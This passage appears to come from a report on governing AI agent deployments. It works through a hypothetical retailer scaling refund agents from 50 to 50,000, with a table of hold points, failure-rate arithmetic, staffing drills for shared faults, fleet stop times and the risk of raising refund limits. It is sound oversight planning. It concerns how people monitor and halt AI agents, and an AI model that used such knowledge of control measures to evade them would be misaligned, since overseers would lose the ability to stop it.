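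Suppose an online retailer buys a language model to answer customers and issue refunds. Each agent handles 50 requests a day, so the pilot of 50 agents handles 2,500 and the planned fleet of 50,000 would handle 2.5 million. The retailer did not train the model, and none of the AI laws in the table would stop it from expanding the fleet. It could set its own hold points as follows.

| Change | Evidence | Judge | Approximate cost |
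|---|---|---|---|
| First customers | 3,000 old requests replayed without a serious error | Managers of customer service and security | A little over a day of running the pilot agents |
| Staff stop approving each action | 30,000 live requests that staff decide separately | Internal auditor | 12 days and 1,000 staff hours |
| Fleet passes 500, 5,000 and 50,000 | Drills with shared faults at each size | Outside reviewer with access to the logs | Two weeks at each size, plus monitoring |
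| Agents start to change customers' accounts | Another 30,000 requests, of the new kind | Internal auditor | 1,000 staff hours |
| Limit for refunds without approval rises from $50 to $500 | Staff's past decisions on refunds between the two limits | Finance director or insurer | Continued checking in the meantime |

The first record supports a failure rate of up to 0.1 per cent. At that rate there could be two or three failures a day in the pilot, which staff can catch, but 2,500 a day in the full fleet. The second record supports a rate ten times lower, which could still mean 250 failures a day. Checking every request would no longer be practical, because 2.5 million a day at two minutes each would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. The firm would have to decide whether it can correct 250 failures a day and which kinds of request should still go to a person.

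The drills test whether a firm has enough employees to help when many agents need it at once. Suppose a payment service fails and every agent asks an employee for help, each request takes three minutes, and customers will wait half an hour. The pilot needs five employees, but the full fleet needs 5,000, more than the firm will have. A drill with 500 agents, which would need 50 employees, would reveal the coming shortage early enough to redesign the agents so that they pause safely and tell customers to come back later.

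The reviewer should also time how long it takes to stop the fleet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the retailer's 50,000 agents work around the clock, they would handle about 1,000 more requests during a 35-second stop and about 104,000 during an hour-long one. The pilot would handle only one request in 35 seconds and about 100 in an hour, so nobody would have noticed a slow stop.

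Raising the refund limit is the change most likely to pass without discussion. If a shared fault made each of the 50 pilot agents issue one wrong refund at the limit, the firm would lose $2,500 under the $50 rule and $25,000 under the $500 rule. A manager could reasonably approve the higher limit during the pilot, but with 50,000 agents that limit would let the same fault cost $25 million. The reviewer at each new fleet size therefore has to reopen earlier decisions to relax limits, starting with those approved because the fleet was small.
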